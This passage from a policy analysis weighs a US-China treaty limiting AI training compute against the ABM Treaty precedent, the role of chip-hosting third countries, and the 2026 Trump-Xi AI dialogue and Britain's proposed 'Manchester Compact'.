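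That system is a poor basis for a treaty. It governs the release of finished models, whereas a compute threshold has to apply before a model is trained. China also could not rely on American rules that it was not allowed to read. An Illinois law that requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028 is public, but one state's law could not secure an international commitment. China's government can probably instruct its companies faster than the American government can, but outsiders would find it harder to learn what the instructions were.

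Other countries would matter far more than they did in 1972. Article IX of the treaty barred each side from transferring ABM systems to other states or deploying them abroad, which was enough when only two countries had the technology. Almost a fifth of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China, according to Epoch AI's figures. A developer could avoid a limit at home by renting chips in one of these countries, and some of their governments may want to train large models themselves. Daley treats a purely bilateral agreement as a simplification and accepts that a real agreement would need the cooperation of states that host chips.

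The United States has some influence over those states because it controls much of what they want to buy. In May 2025, as Washington negotiated large chip sales abroad, a Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis warned that rushed deals could give control of a strategic technology to countries whose interests only partly match American ones. Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) article recommended sorting countries into tiers and using access to chips as leverage. Washington could use the same leverage to make monitoring a condition of sale, but only if it did so before the chips arrived and before buyers could get comparable ones from China.

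### Where the governments stand

The two governments held their first official AI dialogue of this round in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump did not sound interested in a limit when Xi came to Washington later that month. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and adding that China's position was the same. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down.

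At that summit they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) The agreement does not restrict either country's development and has no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan therefore classes it with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding between rivals. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in 1963, nine years before the ABM Treaty, so a modest start doesn't rule out a stronger agreement later.

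Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they both favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He also said that he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control. Trump had moved slightly in eight weeks, from leaving AI alone to accepting some undefined minimum. Neither leader is on record as proposing a limit on training.

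The next round of the dialogue was due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), but as of 5 December there seems to have been no public announcement that it took place. The dispute over chips was also still unresolved. Ng (2026) expected the leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Britain wants a wider agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks would go further than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed, but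 the stated aims do not include a limit on training. The G20 includes some of the other countries that host chips, but not Taiwan, the main source of the most advanced ones.
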